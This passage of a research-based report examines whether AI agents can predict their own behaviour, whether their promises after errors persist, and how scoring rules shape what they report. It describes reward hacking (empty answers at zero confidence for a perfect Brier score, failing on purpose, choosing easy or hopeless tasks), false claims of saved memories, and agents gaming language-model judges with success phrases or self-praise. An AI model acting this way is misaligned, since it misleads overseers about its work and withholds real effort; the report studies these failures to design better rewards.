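| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Training greatly improved the models' predictions of single answers but hardly changed their ability to predict rates. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it is about to give, which it learns to report through training, and that no single prompt would contain information about how the model behaves across hundreds of situations. They haven't tested this explanation, and it leaves one result unexplained. A model that can predict its answers should be better at predicting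 its rates when it sees the exact test items, but after training, those predictions improved only slightly for Llama and Qwen and got worse for Gemma and DeepSeek.

Training can teach models to predict their answers to short prompts, but this is less useful in practice because anyone who wants to know an answer can run the prompt. Self-predictions would be most valuable for long or dangerous situations that are hard to stage, and there is little evidence that models can predict their behaviour in those.

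Developers could instead train a model on its measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using a measure of how readily each one agrees with statements. All four got better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed the tendency itself. The change was about five times as large in Llama-3.3-70B as in Gemma-4-31B, and the retrained Llama's predictions partly described its behaviour before the training. Developers therefore have to measure a model's behaviour again after training it this way and score its predictions against the new rates.

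Predictions of single answers may adapt better. After Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, even though they had not trained it to predict the new answers.

### "I will not do that again"

Suppose a coding agent deletes a user's uncommitted work, apologises, and writes, "I will not do that again." The promise can affect later conversations only if something carries it into them.

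| What could carry the promise | How long it lasts | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Until the session ends or the software trims old messages | Whether the message is still in the model's context |
| A saved memory | Until someone deletes it | Whether the agent saved it, and whether new sessions load it |
| An instruction file | As long as new sessions read the file | Whether the file contains the rule |
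| The model's weights, the numbers that training sets | Until further training or a change of model | Whether behaviour changed after training |

If none of these carries the promise, the next session starts with the same model and no record of what happened. The agent might still avoid the error, since most sessions don't involve deleting anybody's work. But the promise won't have made the error less likely, and the user probably thought it meant something had changed. A scorer can check this immediately by looking for the saved memory or the edited file. The agent's word isn't enough. When Tang and colleagues tested open-weight models with a memory tool, the models falsely claimed to have done something, typically saved a preference, in 10.4% of replies.

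In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six AI systems to write messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a partner. When a system complied, they told it in the same conversation that its reply was harmful, and it acknowledged this. They then sent the same prompts in new sessions, where nothing carried over from the first conversation, on the same day and a week later. Between 96% and 100% of the prompts produced harmful messages again. Four of the six systems had refused fewer than 1% of the requests to begin with, so repeated compliance was almost inevitable for them. The test concerned acknowledgements rather than explicit promises, but a promise made in the first conversation wouldn't have carried over either.

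Even when the promise is still in the conversation, the agent may not act on it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged a user's correction in 93.5% of coding cases but revised their work in 86.4%. In writing tasks, they made the change more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged the correction (84.0%). Acknowledging a correction was therefore an imperfect guide to whether a model had followed it.

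A record of a mistake can make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gave very small models a list of possible actions before and after they saw one fail. In one model with 360 million parameters, the failed action's share of probability rose from 9% to 86%. Larger models may well behave differently, but a team shouldn't assume that a note describing an error will prevent another.

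### Rerunning the situation

A later session without the error is weak evidence that the agent kept its promise. If the agent deletes uncommitted work in 5% of sessions like this one, there is a 36% chance that it won't delete any in the next 20, even if its behavior hasn't changed. To find out whether the promise has any effect, a team has to rerun the situation many times, with and without the promise in the model's context.

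No published study appears to have tested whether a model keeps a promise not to repeat an error. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), a working manuscript, comes close. In a simulation based on a court case, the model Gemma 3 12B traded silver for a bank while another bank's trader asked it to help manipulate the price. In some runs, its context included messages in which the real trader from the case agreed to collude, presented as the model's own. These messages had no clear effect on how often the model traded as requested, but the experiment had only ten runs at each of four levels of message history and could have missed a moderate effect. The messages also committed the model to misconduct, and a promise to avoid misconduct might work differently.

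Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied apologies in a game where each player can cooperate or defect, which means gaining at the other's expense. They told models how the previous round had gone, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. When told that it had defected against a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. When told that both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't. The apologies may not have caused these differences, because the models chose when to apologise. Claude might have apologised mainly when it was already going to cooperate.

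A proper test would decide at random which runs include the promise. For the agent that deleted uncommitted work, a team could restore a copy of the project and compare four versions of the context.

| What the agent sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The task alone | How often the error happens anyway |
| The task and a record of the error | Whether seeing the error helps or hurts |
| The task, the record and the agent's promise | Whether the promise adds anything to the record |
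| The task, the record and a user's instruction not to repeat the error | Whether an instruction works better than a promise |

If the agent makes the error in 30% of runs that include only the record, the team would need about 120 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. The tasks should also vary, because an agent could learn to leave one folder alone and still delete uncommitted work somewhere else. To test a promise about future sessions, the team should start each run in a new session and let the agent's memory or instruction file supply the promise. Pasting the promise in by hand would test whether it changes the agent's behavior, but not whether it would be present in a later session.

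## How scoring changes what is reported and what is done

A proper score gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, as long as they can't affect what they are forecasting. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, while most work on scoring makes it without saying so. An agent that forecasts the success of its own work breaks the assumption, because it can make the work fail.

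### A perfect score for failing on purpose

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of fixing a bug if it tries, and reports this chance honestly. Its expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.24 when *p* is 0.6. If it instead submits an empty patch and reports a 0% chance of success, its loss is zero.

This can happen when developers use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a model they had already trained to answer questions correctly and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned it a perfect Brier score even though its accuracy was zero.

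The repair is to add a reward *w* for success. Honest work then earns an average of

*wp* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*[*w* − (1 − *p*)],

while failing on purpose earns nothing. Honest work pays better when *w* is greater than 1 − *p*. With *w* = 0.5, the agent would still gain by throwing away every task on which its chance is below 50%. With *w* = 1, honest work pays better on any task it has some chance of completing, and its expected reward is *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the agent also does best by choosing the approach most likely to work.

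No fixed reward repairs the logarithmic score in this way. With *w* = 1, the agent does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Raising *w* to 5 lowers this threshold to about 2% but doesn't remove it.

Even the repaired Brier reward gives an agent little reason to work on hard tasks. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward if only success counts, but 0.0075 if the reward includes the Brier term. With that term, raising the chance from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. If an agent also has reason to limit its effort, it might skip the hard task. A larger *w* reduces this problem.

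### Results of training with the repaired reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with *w* = 1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They ran a second experiment on mathematics.

| | Reward for correctness only | Correctness and Brier term |
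|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training: ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics: ECE | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The model learned more than the base rate. Always stating 62.1% on HotpotQA would have scored about 0.235, and the model scored 0.21.

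They also tried the logarithmic score, again with a reward of 1 for success. In a toy task where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution, it learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, where accuracy fell only to 59.5%. A reward can therefore have a loophole that the model doesn't learn to exploit, at least when the model is small and goes through the training data only once.

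Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this loophole "confidence reward hacking". They prove that a reward of 1 for success is safe only if the weight on the Brier term is at most 1, which is equivalent to *w* ≥ 1. They also report that models trained with unsafe rewards can learn to exploit the loophole selectively on realistic question sets.

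*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss of accuracy from the Brier term than Damani and colleagues' results suggest. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The model trained with the combined reward was less accurate than one trained only for correctness on two hard sets of competition problems, AIME24 (32.8% against 40.0%) and AIME25 (24.1% against 28.3%). On three easier sets it was two or three points more accurate. The size of the effect depends on how the correctness-trained model's confidence was obtained. When the researchers took it from the model's output probabilities instead of asking for it, the correctness-trained model was the more accurate of the two on all five sets.

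The formula would lead us to expect losses on hard problems. When the chance of success is below 50%, *p*² rises more slowly than *p*, so an improvement raises the combined reward less than it would raise a reward for correctness alone. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these results are weak evidence for that explanation. Ma and colleagues suggest a different one. In their view, the changes that would raise an overconfident model's accuracy tend to conflict with those that would improve its calibration.

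Their remedy is to apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. The calibration reward then can't directly train the model to give worse answers. Across the five sets, this gave an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.13, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for the combined reward.

Hathidara applied rewards of this kind to an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Task success stayed at about 20%, while expected calibration error across all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Most of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better), and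 the trained agents had scores of 0.044 to 0.054.

In the first three steps, the agents' AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mostly because they recognised sooner which tasks they would fail. They didn't detectably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

### When readers act on the forecast

A forecast can also change the outcome because people act on it. Suppose a patch has a 40% chance of working as submitted, and a human review would raise this to 90%. The team reviews every patch that the agent gives less than a 50% chance of working.

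| Agent's forecast | Review | Actual chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | 90% | 0.34 |
| 49% | Yes | 90% | 0.26 |
| 50% | No | 40% | 0.25 |
| 90% | No | 40% | 0.49 |

In this example, a forecast below 50% triggers a review, which gives the patch a 90% chance of success. Without the review, the chance is 40%, so no forecast can be accurate. A forecast of 50% has the lowest expected loss, but it avoids the review that would probably have made the patch succeed. A reward of 1 for success would make the agent prefer the review, but its best forecast would then be just under 50%, when the actual chance is 90%.

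*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) treats a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is published. Such a forecast exists if the chance of the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. For example, if the chance of a review fell steadily from 90% for a forecast of 0% to 40% for a forecast of 100%, a forecast of 60% would be accurate. But under the Brier score, the forecaster would get a slightly better expected score by stating 57.5%, which would make the actual chance about 61%.

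"Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules" proves that when a forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper score sometimes gives the best expected score to a dishonest forecast. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the honest one. For events with two outcomes, some scores bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the outcome responds to the forecast. There is no such limit when the response jumps at a 50% forecast. These scores are also impractical, because they make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In the paper's simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

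Sometimes more than one forecast is honest, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a bank run, and readers' reactions would make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each accurate. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected loss, so it provides no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would make a run less likely.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome, in a theoretical model where the user can carry out audits. Teams may find it easier to change who sees the forecast or when they check the outcome.

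To score a claim about a patch, the team can save the version the agent submitted and run the tests on it. The reviewer can then improve the patch without affecting the score. This doesn't work for a claim such as "this release will cause no outage in the next month", because the team releases only the reviewed version.

For those claims, the team can withhold the forecast from everyone who could act on it, but then the forecast can't help anyone decide what to review. As a compromise, the team can hide a random tenth of the forecasts and score only those. If the agent can't tell which ones the team will hide, its best strategy is to state the chance of success without a forecast-triggered review. But if low forecasts would have sent 300 patches to review, about 30 of them will miss that review. The team will also need ten times as many forecasts to score the same number. Oesterheld and colleagues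 cite earlier proposals of both kinds, including forecasts about situations in which nobody reads the forecast, and decisions made partly at random.

Stopping an agent from failing on purpose requires either a reward for success or a separate forecaster that has no control over the work. Hiding forecasts from reviewers doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

### Easy tasks, hedges and confident endings

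An agent that chooses its own tasks can improve its score without getting better at anything. If it is perfectly calibrated, its expected Brier loss is 0.24 on tasks with a 60% chance of success and about 0.05 on tasks with either a 95% or a 5% chance, so choosing tasks it will almost certainly fail helps as much as choosing easy ones. The selective behaviour that Tan and colleagues found is a version of this, in which the model in effect turns some questions into certain failures. Assigning the agent's tasks can prevent this kind of selection, and comparing the agent with a baseline for the same tasks can at least limit its effect.

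An agent can also avoid a bad score by being too vague to score. Hathidara's training discouraged agents from leaving out their confidence by treating a missing number as 50% and withholding part of the reward. After training, the agents gave a readable number every time. But rewarding the number doesn't make the surrounding words more specific. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its comments on its uncertainty remained generic and often didn't mention any particular step of the solution.

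Rewarding calibration alone would encourage an agent to always state the base rate, so Hathidara also reported discrimination.

An agent whose work is judged by a language model may be able to gain more by sounding successful than by doing the task. Advani found that judges scored customer-service conversations 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they contained phrases such as "successfully", whether or not the agent had done the task. None of the five judges exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. In the simulated apps, where agents wrote no closing message, judges tended to treat long sequences of actions as a sign of success, and their best AUROC was 0.54.

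Those agents weren't trained on the judges' verdicts, but Yang and colleagues cite two systems that learned to exploit their evaluators. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON learned to add comments praising its own answers. But in another test they cite, persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

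### Rewarding guesses and confessions

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading answers only as right or wrong teaches models to guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the threshold is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises a model's average score only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

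Some training results fit this argument. When Ma and colleagues trained a model only for correctness, its average confidence on AIME24 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got most of the problems wrong. Rewarding "I don't know" is a crude remedy. When Damani and colleagues gave half a point for it, expected calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.31. They suggest that this reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above one threshold, and that the model may stop attempting hard questions and so never learn to solve them.

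Stating a probability of 80% is like agreeing to answer under every threshold below 80% and declining under every higher one. Tan and colleagues show that adding up the points across all thresholds gives a reward that encourages both honest probabilities and correct answers. If each threshold *t* has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the sum equals the reward Damani and colleagues used.

OpenAI has also tried separating the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), a model answers and then writes a "confession", a report on whether it followed its instructions. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the answer's reward, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in new situations. When the model lied or left out a failing in its answer,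 it often admitted this in its confession, and its confessions became modestly more honest with training.

The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession's reward. If the judge is easy to fool, training could reward a convincing denial instead. A model also can't confess to an error it hasn't detected, such as the database routine in Yang and colleagues' example that silently discarded every command. If developers later penalise answers because of what the confessions revealed, admitting a failing will again lead to a penalty.

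### Using a score to measure or to train

If a team uses a score only for measurement rather than training, the model has no chance to learn to exploit it. Wrong outcome labels also do less damage. A faulty test may mislead someone reading the score, but training on its results would teach the model to predict those results, including the wrong ones.

The main argument for training is that asking a model for better forecasts does little. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the Brier term reduced it to 0.03.

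A third option is to leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model to predict when it will be right. In the same experiment, such a model reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, and it couldn't make the answers worse because it didn't influence them. On the six unfamiliar sets, its ECE was close to that of the model trained with the Brier term (0.24 against 0.21), but its Brier score was clearly worse (0.27 against 0.21). Running two models takes more compute, but a team that mainly needs reliable probabilities on familiar tasks may prefer this to retraining the agent.

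A team that does train on a score also needs a measure it doesn't train on. The model with an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA had an ECE seven times as high on other questions. Testing on new tasks can also reveal side effects. One model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics did well in that subject but got only 43.8% of other questions right, compared with 50.9% for a similar model. It often found the correct answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

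The held-out measure should use outcomes from a different source where possible. If the reward came from automated tests, for example, maintainers could review a random sample of the patches. The team should also track the success rate, since a model that fails on purpose can be perfectly calibrated. If developers repeatedly use the held-out results to choose between versions of the model, those results become part of the selection process, and the team will need new tasks to measure the chosen version's reliability.
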